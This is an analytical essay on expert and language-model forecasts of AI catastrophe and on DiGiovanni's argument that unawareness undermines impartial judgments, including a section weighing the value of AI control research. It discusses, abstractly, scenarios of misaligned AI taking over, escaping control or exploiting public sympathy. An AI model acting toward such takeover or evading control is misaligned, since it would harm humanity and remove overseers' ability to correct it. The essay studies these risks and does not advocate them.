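The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel that answers new questions every few months. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its 339 experts. In May and June 2026 the panel estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 per cent of humanity died within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the experts' medians.

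| By the end of | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These figures can't extend the AI Impacts series, because the question is about how many people die. A coup that killed few people would not qualify, and neither would people losing all their influence without anyone dying. The panel forecast a slide into authoritarian rule as a separate question.

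The panel's median expert gave a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe from any cause by 2100 if AI progress is rapid. In 2022 the same institute ran a tournament for specialists in various global risks and for superforecasters, people with strong records in short-range forecasting. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives medians of 20 per cent for the specialists and 9 per cent for the superforecasters. So there is no sign of a rise in this comparison either, though the experts were different people and the 2022 forecasts did not assume rapid AI progress.

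Audiences who choose to attend a discussion of AI risk give much higher estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted an AI Impacts question for people attending an event at Harvard, whose average answer beforehand was 50.5 per cent. This is about three times the 16.2 per cent average of AI researchers in 2023, but it does not show that estimates tripled, because the two groups had little in common and the Harvard version added the word "unimpeded" and offered ranges instead of a blank space.

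In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question about future AI advances (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). Their median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, compared with 0 to 70 per cent for human researchers. Newer models did not give higher estimates, but the ranges they stated had higher upper ends.

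When asked for the most likely cause, the models chose loss of control over AI in 88 per cent of answers. Competitive pressure, the category closest to a gradual loss of influence, got 10 per cent, and malicious use got almost none. The answers therefore barely reflect recent arguments about coups and disempowerment. Kauk doubts that these are independent judgments, since 18 per cent of the explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. The models may mostly be repeating published figures, in which case their agreement is not further evidence for those figures.

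Combining separate estimates can give a much higher figure than asking a single question. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's experts gave each of 18 kinds of risk at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. If the 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts one question, with a lower bar for deaths: would AI cause an event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage? They put the chance at 62 per cent by 2050, and the chance that such an event would come by 2031, if it came at all, at one in four, which implies about 16 per cent by 2031. Some gap is expected, because the risks on the MIT list overlap and its definition of catastrophe also includes intangible harms on the scale of civilisation. But anyone who compared a total built from a long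 list with an older single estimate would see a large rise, which might not reflect any change in what forecasters believe.

### Named forecasters

Individuals' statements are hard to compare over time, even though the person stays the same, because the definition and the time horizon keep changing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence (2025)* quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who in 2023 gave a 20 per cent probability that AI "turns out catastrophic". It also quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who gave 10 to 25 per cent to something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization".

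*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the same figures for both. This may mean that the estimates stayed stable through the arguments of early 2025, or only that the list repeats the earlier statements. It also gives 46 per cent for Paul Christiano and warns that people mean different things by "doom". Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that in September 2026 Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". This sounds more worried, but it gives no probability to compare with the earlier 46 per cent.

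The warning in that headline came from Evan Hubinger, lead author of the 2019 paper on learned optimisation, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such numbers sound scientific but have no data behind them. The article also shows how easily a forecast's time frame gets lost, since it quotes "within the next decade" and a few lines later restates this as "by 2030".

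Other recent figures are higher. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, at about 50 per cent with no stated time horizon. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70 per cent within three years if governments neither regulate AI nor coordinate a slowdown. We can't tell whether either estimate has changed, because we don't have earlier answers to the same questions.

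### Why a total might stay the same

Suppose three forecasters each leave their total probability of catastrophe unchanged after the argument about gradual disempowerment appears. The first had always counted any permanent loss of control as a catastrophe, so the scenario only added detail to a risk she had already included. The second had reserved the right amount of probability for hypotheses not yet conceived, and moved some of it to this scenario. The third never heard of the argument. Their published totals alone don't show why each one stayed the same.

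The design of the AI Impacts question about long-run outcomes favours refinement. Its five options run from extremely good to extremely bad and cover every outcome, so any new scenario falls under one of them and respondents do not need a catch-all. The probability they give to bad outcomes could still rise if they moved a scenario out of a better category, or if a new argument made them reinterpret old evidence.

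There is also some evidence that AI researchers reserve probability for unlisted scenarios. Around 2021, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* asked 135 researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among five scenarios and "other scenarios". Among the 75 who replied, the median for each named scenario was between 10 and 12.5 per cent, and the median for "other" was 20 per cent. Unlike the students with the fault tree, these researchers did not neglect the catch-all category.

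The forecaster can compare this with her own reserve. Her listed catastrophes add up to 0.18 when τ is 0.10, so unlisted ones would need 0.045 to make up 20 per cent of the total. She has set aside 0.05. But some respondents described the scenarios they had in mind, most of which had no public write-up. Part of that 20 per cent therefore belonged to possibilities somebody had already conceived, and the share for unconceived ones must have been smaller.

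In the same survey, 69 per cent of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for the scenario most people remember from *Superintelligence*. They may have stopped believing in it, or they may only have added a new scenario, which lowers the shares of the old ones because shares of a catastrophe must add up to 1. If the forecaster moves 0.06 from "good outcome" to the gradual loss of influence, takeover stays at 0.12 but falls from 60 to 46 per cent of her total risk.

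There is also evidence for inattention. In 2023 AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than people. Those who had thought about it little or very little gave extinction or disempowerment a median probability of 5 per cent, the same as the median for all respondents. AI Impacts correctly uses this result to show that worried respondents did not produce the headline figure. The survey's example for the "very little" option was "I can't remember thinking about this", and people who chose it can hardly have weighed the arguments of 2019.

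Knowledge of the arguments may still affect people's estimates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* notes that participants who had thought more about AI risk seemed to give higher numbers, and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned. New arguments could therefore raise the total risk estimates of the few who read them without changing the median. Alternatively, people who are already worried may read more about AI risk. Surveys taken at one time can't distinguish these explanations.

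### Why a total might rise

A rise could be due to improvements in AI rather than to new scenarios. For example, an expert might share the panel's medians for 2100, which are 2 per cent if progress is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid. If she ignores anything in between and gives rapid progress a 20 per cent chance, her total is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 per cent. If new models persuade her to raise that chance to 50 per cent, her total becomes 6 per cent, although her list of scenarios has not changed.

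Expectations of progress can shift quickly, as they did among AI Impacts respondents between 2022 and 2023. The panel has also begun to track such shifts, and for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, its members updated their answers to a summer 2025 question about AI's effect on society by 2040. If a panel's risk estimates rose along with its expectations of progress, those expectations would be the obvious explanation to check.

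Progress and new scenarios are not completely separate, since better models also make new dangers conceivable, such as emergent misalignment. But conditional questions at least show how much of a change in a forecast comes from expecting more capable systems. The Forecasting Research Institute used such questions in a study of AI and biological risk. The median expert's annual risk estimate was 0.3 per cent, and it rose to 1.5 per cent if language models gained certain capabilities.

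### Data that would tell the explanations apart

A survey could separate these explanations if it went back to the same people every year and asked them, in this order:

1. their total risk, with a written definition of catastrophe and no list of scenarios;
2. their total if AI progress is slow and if it is rapid, and the chance of each;
3. how they would divide the catastrophes among named scenarios and "something nobody has described";
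4. which of the named scenarios they had heard of before.

The organisers would also give a random half of the respondents a description of a new scenario, and the other half an equally detailed description of a scenario that everyone already knows. They would then ask both halves for the total again. The second description is needed because a detailed story can inflate an estimate.

| Explanation | What the answers would show |
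|---|---|
| Refinement | The total stays the same, even among people who have just read about the scenario, and it takes its share from named scenarios |
| A well-sized catch-all | The total stays the same, and the share for "something nobody has described" falls |
| Inattention | The total is steady from year to year but moves among people who have just read about the scenario |
| AI progress | The total rises, but the estimates for slow and rapid progress do not |

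The Forecasting Research Institute's panel comes closest to such a test, since it surveys the same experts repeatedly and already includes questions about slow and rapid progress. It would need a definition of catastrophe that doesn't depend on deaths, and an entry for scenarios it doesn't describe. The Harvard survey polled its audience before and after an event, but everyone attended the event, so it has no comparison group.

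Events are unlikely to settle the matter soon. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and specialists did about equally well on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, even though they had disagreed widely about the long-run risks. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 people who tried to find out why they disagreed about such risks. The concerned group put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 per cent. The questions they could expect to see answered by 2030 accounted for little of the gap.

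## Whether such forecasts can still guide action

Many values of τ are defensible given past discoveries and expert surveys, so the forecaster may prefer an imprecise credence. Suppose she allows any τ from 0.02 to 0.30 and any catastrophic share q of the catch-all from 0.1 to 0.9. Her total risk is still 0.20(1 − τ) + qτ.

| | q = 0.1 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.02 | 0.198 | 0.214 |
| τ = 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.41 |

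Her total is therefore between 0.17 and 0.41. If a government would pay for a safety programme whenever the risk exceeds 0.10, she can advise it to pay, but if its threshold is 0.30, she can't say whether it should.

Anthony DiGiovanni argues that impartial altruists are in that second position whenever they try to choose the action that does the most good. Impartial altruists give moral weight to everyone their actions affect, however distant in space or time. He made the argument in a series of posts on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, a website for people who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible.

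### Ranking two options despite a range

A wide range of total risk does not by itself prevent a comparison. Suppose a licensing rule would cut the probability of catastrophe by a tenth, whatever the values of τ and q. The forecaster's range is 0.17 to 0.41 without the rule and 0.153 to 0.369 with it. These ranges overlap, but she should compare the two options at the same values of τ and q, and the risk is always lower with the rule.

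DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, uses the same test, by which one option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every probability distribution the person deciding finds defensible. If each option has the higher expected value under some of them, the two are incomparable, and that person has no reason of this kind to prefer either.

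Side effects can make options impossible to compare. Suppose a different rule lowers the risk among the listed outcomes from 0.20 to 0.15, but passing its tests makes companies complacent about dangers the tests do not cover. The catastrophic share of the catch-all then rises.

| Effect on q | Change in total risk if τ = 0.02 | Change if τ = 0.30 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.049 | −0.035 | The rule is better |
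| Rises from 0.50 to 0.60 | −0.047 | −0.005 | The rule is better |
| Rises from 0.50 to 0.70 | −0.045 | +0.025 | Incomparable |

The rule is better throughout her range if it raises q by less than about 0.117. She can rank the options without knowing τ or q, but she has to set an upper bound on how much the rule could worsen dangers she has not conceived.

### The premises

*Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) restates the argument with three premises about preferences that a person holds because she has impartially compared the consequences of two actions.

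1. The normative premise: to justify such a preference for A over B, she must have grounds to expect that an idealised version of herself, who could add up all the possible consequences, would give A the higher expected value. She does not have to calculate it herself.
2. The conceptual premise: if her understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, she has no grounds to expect A's value to be higher than B's, lower or equal. She should neither invent a precise number nor force herself to make a best guess.
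3. The empirical premise: because of unawareness, everyone's understanding of every pair of actions is that coarse.

It follows that nobody has an impartial altruistic justification for preferring one action to another. People can still act on compassion or a rule against dishonesty, since neither depends on an action's total consequences, so DiGiovanni does not conclude that nothing matters.

The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill reject the conceptual premise. They argue that unawareness is no more of a problem for expected value than ordinary uncertainty, since in both cases we lack information and have to weigh possibilities anyway. DiGiovanni answers that under ordinary uncertainty we can at least specify the outcomes we are weighing. Joe Roussos had discussed the problem in a 2021 workshop talk, *Unawareness for Longtermists*, which DiGiovanni cites on this point. (Longtermists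 think that improving the far future is a moral priority.)

According to the empirical premise, people have not thought of some outcomes and have described the rest too vaguely to evaluate. For example, "Misaligned AI takes over" includes a future in which the AI turns everything within reach into paperclips and one in which it leaves humans 1 per cent of the reachable universe. A person who cares about all consequences needs to know how much weight to put on each of these futures.

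People also consider a biased sample of hypotheses, because they tend to notice those that interest them or that their friends discuss. Someone who likes to act may think mostly of reasons that acting will help. And earlier discoveries have reversed people's judgments about what does good. One of DiGiovanni's examples is early campaigning about the dangers of AI, which may have encouraged people to found the companies that now build it.

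### AI control as a test case

DiGiovanni applies the argument to AI control, research on keeping AI systems from doing serious harm even if they are misaligned. A simplified model has four possible futures: rogue AI systems, benevolent humans or malevolent humans permanently set the values that guide civilisation, or something else happens. The effect of control research is the sum, across the four futures, of the change it makes in each future's probability multiplied by that future's value.

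Suppose it lowers the probability of a rogue-AI future by 0.020, and raises the probabilities of the other three by 0.010, 0.001 and 0.009. If the four futures are worth 0.7, 2.0, −0.2 and 0, the net effect is

−0.020 × 0.7 + 0.010 × 2.0 + 0.001 × (−0.2) + 0.009 × 0 = +0.0058.

If a future under benevolent humans is worth only 0.2, the net effect is −0.0122. DiGiovanni gives two more pairs of estimates in which a small change reverses the sign.

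| What changes between the two estimates | Control research does good | Control research does harm |
|---|---|---|
| How good a future under benevolent humans would be | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |
| Whether the research lowers or raises the chance of a rogue-AI future | +0.0005 | −0.0045 |
| Whether the probability taken from rogue AI goes to benevolent humans or mostly to "something else" | +0.0010 | −0.0003 |

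Control research might raise the chance of a rogue-AI future by making companies complacent. It might also intensify a race between developers that ends in war, one form of "something else".

DiGiovanni acknowledges that the numbers are made up and that nobody has evidence to narrow them. Averaging them would only hide an arbitrary choice of weights. A small advantage for one option would not decide between them either. If control research had an extra benefit of 0.001 in every case, the first pair would become +0.0068 and −0.0112, and the options would still be incomparable. If the options had been exactly equal, any extra benefit would have decided between them.

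Greaves and MacAskill doubt that a reasonable person's range would be this wide. They think that on every probability assignment in a reasonable set, reducing AI risk saves more than 0.001 lives per $100 in expectation. DiGiovanni replies that they underestimate how easily such work can backfire. A reader who is sure that benevolent humans would create a better future than rogue AI can dismiss the first row of the table. The other two rows do not depend on that comparison, and rejecting them requires evidence about what control research does in practice.

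### Doubts about the normative premise

The EA Forum ran a competition for critiques of the argument and published selected entries in August during its *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026). The competition drew 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett, *Results*, 2026). The judges were DiGiovanni and the researchers Andreas Mogensen and Jesse Clifton. They awarded the ordinary prizes but withheld a special prize of up to $50,000, because no essay had significantly changed their minds.

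An essayist using the name Impartial Partially defends bracketing, the idea that people should base decisions on the consequences they can assess and set the others aside. In this version, you ask whether your choice would be better or worse for each person, then ignore everyone for whom you can't tell. If option A would help one person and you can't tell how it would affect anyone else, you should choose A. The essayist defends this by arguing that altruistic reasons come from individual people, not from an abstract total.

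DiGiovanni found this more persuasive than before but doubted that it would settle many real choices. A donation to a malaria charity seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and it remains unclear whether the good outweighs the bad. This worry is fair if the method has to count people in the far future. Someone who counts only people alive today would avoid it but would no longer be impartial in DiGiovanni's sense.

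Elliott Thornley won first prize for arguing that some actions can be ruled out even when values are imprecise. Suppose a donor can fund one of three projects. The first is worth 100 if the main unlisted danger comes from a single AI system, and nothing if it comes from many interacting ones. The second is worth nothing if the danger comes from a single system, and 100 if it comes from many. The third is a compromise worth 40 in either case. The donor can say only that the probability that the danger comes from a single system is between 0.1 and 0.9.

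Neither specialised project beats the compromise throughout this range, because each is worth only 10 at one end. But if the donor tosses a fair coin to choose between the specialised projects, the expected value is 50 at every probability. She therefore has an impartial reason not to fund the compromise. Thornley recommends excluding actions that are best under no defensible distribution, and choosing one that is uniquely best under at least one such distribution.

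Clifton, who judged the essay, called this a neat argument but thought that being best under a single distribution was very weak support. Staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be the best choice under one distribution but terrible under another that favours leaving to campaign for a pause. Thornley's argument counts against the claim that no such preference is ever justified. How far it applies in practice is less clear, because the donor has to know that the projects are worth 100 and 40, and DiGiovanni denies that anyone knows this about total consequences.

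Magnus Vinding objects that, under this test, an option can be better on every distribution but one and still count as "incomparable". Vinding would let preferences come in degrees, and suggests one possible measure, which divides the difference between the midpoints of two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. The licensing rule that cuts every risk by a tenth is better in every case, but it scores only about 0.13 because the formula compares the two ranges as wholes rather than case by case.

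Clifton suggested using the midpoint of the differences between the options instead. For the rule that raises q by 0.20, the change in total risk ranges from −0.045 to +0.025, with a midpoint of −0.010, so the rule is slightly better. But Clifton's main concern was that nobody can say exactly where such ranges end. If the forecaster allowed τ to go up to 0.40 instead of 0.30, the top of the range would be +0.05 and the midpoint +0.0025, so the rule would be slightly worse.

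Other critics find the three premises, taken together, less obvious than the claim that some actions do more good than others. DiGiovanni answers that nobody can directly perceive which action has better total consequences. We can only infer this from our beliefs about those consequences, and the argument puts those beliefs in doubt.

### Where best guesses stop being trustworthy

People make reasonable decisions every day with incomplete models of what will happen. DiGiovanni accepts this but says that best guesses fail once a comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the missing details. Buhler (2026), in *The Train to Arbitraryland*, asks when this happens.

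The story's passengers ride a train past a series of decisions, starting with whether to press a button that would certainly make humanity vanish. The next is whether to stop a superintelligent AI from trying to kill everyone. Most people would stop it, but one small complication is that a civilisation that survived the attempt might take more care afterwards. This complication matters more at later stations, such as whether to stop a nuclear first strike, which humanity would probably survive. When the passengers reach the decision whether to campaign for a government to take nuclear risk more seriously, they also have to consider that a rival power might read the campaign as a threat.

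The passenger who explains all this gets off before the first realistic decision, but cannot say exactly where the border is. Buhler uses the story to argue that if some comparisons are justified, DiGiovanni needs a reason why every real decision lies beyond the border. Buhler does not claim to have found a realistic case in which a best guess is justified.

A commenter objected that pressing the extinction button is an easy case only because its description includes the consequences. DiGiovanni concedes that people might be able to compare some actions if they had much more evidence and better theories, but thinks such evidence would be very hard to get. The border between actions people can compare and those they can't may well be vague, like the border between a few grains of sand and a heap, but some decisions can still clearly fall in the second group. Because the border is vague, critics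 and defenders have to examine actual decisions one at a time.

Another reply is that human intuition only needs to be slightly better than chance. Forecasters predict geopolitics better than chance without a complete model of it, so perhaps their guesses about what does good are worth something too. DiGiovanni grants that this is weak evidence for trusting such guesses. But the biases in which hypotheses occur to us and the results of explicit models count against trusting them, and it is unclear how to weigh these considerations against each other. The record on geopolitics also comes from questions whose answers people could later check, while nobody has ever checked a guess about the total consequences of an action.

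West (2026) argues in *Unawareness as a computational constraint* that when an argument surprises us, we often already had the relevant facts but had not combined them. West would therefore treat our estimates as the unfinished calculations of a limited reasoner. This view fits some AI risk arguments that emerged late. Kulveit and colleagues, for example, built the case for gradual disempowerment largely from familiar facts about wages, taxes and consumer spending. The view fits less well when the missing facts do not exist yet, as with the behaviour of systems that nobody has built.

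### Whether unknown effects cancel

The simplest reply is that unknown good and bad effects should balance. MacAskill makes this argument about how ordinary actions change who is born over the coming millennia. Any action might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but it is just as likely to prevent one, so we can base our decisions on the effects we can estimate.

For the forecaster, this would mean assuming that a licensing rule leaves q unchanged. Since the rule lowers the listed risk from 0.20 to 0.15, it would then be better throughout her range.

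DiGiovanni answers that not knowing the direction of the unknown effects is different from knowing that they cancel out, and that new discoveries disrupt any cancellation we assume. In the example, someone campaigning for the welfare of AI systems that may be conscious assumes that the campaign's unknown effects cancel out, then realises that public sympathy for AI systems could make it easier for misaligned ones to take over. This discovery should probably change her view of what else she has missed, but it is unclear by how much.

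Robi Rahman, commenting on the post, suggested that if we can learn from discoveries which way our estimates are biased, we can correct the estimates and act on them. DiGiovanni replied that the discoveries point in several directions at once, so no single correction follows.

The cancelling argument works best where we have no reason to expect an effect in one direction rather than the other, as with the identities of future people. It is much weaker when we know how an effect would work but not how strong it would be. For example, complacency among AI companies would raise risk, and good safety habits that spread between companies would lower it, but we have no reason to think these effects are equally strong.

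### Learning when to expect surprises

People can sometimes tell which subjects are likely to surprise them. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson ask how people seem to learn in which situations they are likely to become aware of new possibilities, when nobody can control or foresee which ones will occur to them. They discuss solar radiation management, the proposal to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. A policymaker has more reason to expect unforeseen consequences from an untried technology like this than from repairing a road.

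The forecaster could apply the same reasoning to her own records. Suppose the actual outcome was missing from her list in one of 20 old forecasts about events within one year, and in six of 20 that looked ten years ahead. She would then have grounds for a τ of about 0.05 on short-term questions and 0.30 on long-term ones. These estimates are rough because the samples are small, but they are better grounded than a single value for every question.

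DiGiovanni also thinks that unawareness comes in degrees. We can trust our judgment where we understand the mechanisms well and have a history of success with similar problems. Someone eating a sandwich can ignore the chance that some undiscovered fact about sandwiches will kill her. *Cluelessness* suggests studying the cases in between by testing forecasting methods in fields where people discover important new considerations at different rates. If a method's accuracy fell only slightly as the rate of discovery rose, we would have some reason to trust it on AI.

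A record of past surprises is useful only if the past cases resemble the current one. Ten-year forecasts from a period of slow technological change may be a poor guide to the next ten years of AI. DiGiovanni makes this objection to all extrapolation from smaller problems to the whole future, where it is hard to answer. It is weaker for forecasts of the next few years, because the forecaster can compare her record with events as they happen and widen her range if surprises become more frequent.

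### Bounded questions and total consequences

"Will AI cause a catastrophe by 2040?" is a bounded question if the forecaster says what counts as a catastrophe. She needs only the chance that an outcome missing from her list happens by 2040 and meets that definition; she does not have to evaluate the outcomes themselves. This chance is τq, where τ is the probability that an unlisted outcome happens and q is the probability that such an outcome meets the definition. Since q lies between 0 and 1, her total can vary by at most τ for a given τ. If τ is 0.02 and the listed outcomes contribute 0.196, her total must lie between 0.196 and 0.216.

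The total value of an action's consequences over all time has no such limits. Suppose a familiar good outcome is worth 1, and an unlisted outcome could be worth anywhere from −1,000 to +1,000. At a probability of 0.02, the unlisted outcome would add anything from −20 to +20 to the action's expected value, which could far outweigh the familiar benefit. DiGiovanni's argument is therefore a much bigger problem for judgments about total consequences than for forecasts of an AI catastrophe by a given year.

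In the control example, two of the three reversals depend on how good or bad various futures would be. Someone who asks only whether control research lowers the chance of a rogue-AI future can ignore those two, but not the third, which is that the research might raise that chance.

Some decisions therefore remain hard even when the question is bounded. The forecaster may know roughly how likely a catastrophe is without knowing whether a policy would prevent it. DiGiovanni argues that attempts to influence even near-term events can backfire in ways nobody has foreseen. But she can study whether companies that pass a licensing test become careless elsewhere. If the evidence shows that the effect on q stays below 0.117, the forecaster can recommend the licensing rule across her whole range.

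DiGiovanni would extend the objection to cautious strategies such as saving money, doing more research and keeping options open, because these also have unknown effects on the far future. A government that keeps the right to revise its licensing tests does not need to answer the objection if its aim is to protect its citizens over the next few decades. Wanting to keep people alive today from being killed or losing control of their lives is reason enough to act on a forecast. An impartial altruist may share that aim but, if DiGiovanni is right, cannot justify it by claiming that it makes the whole future better.
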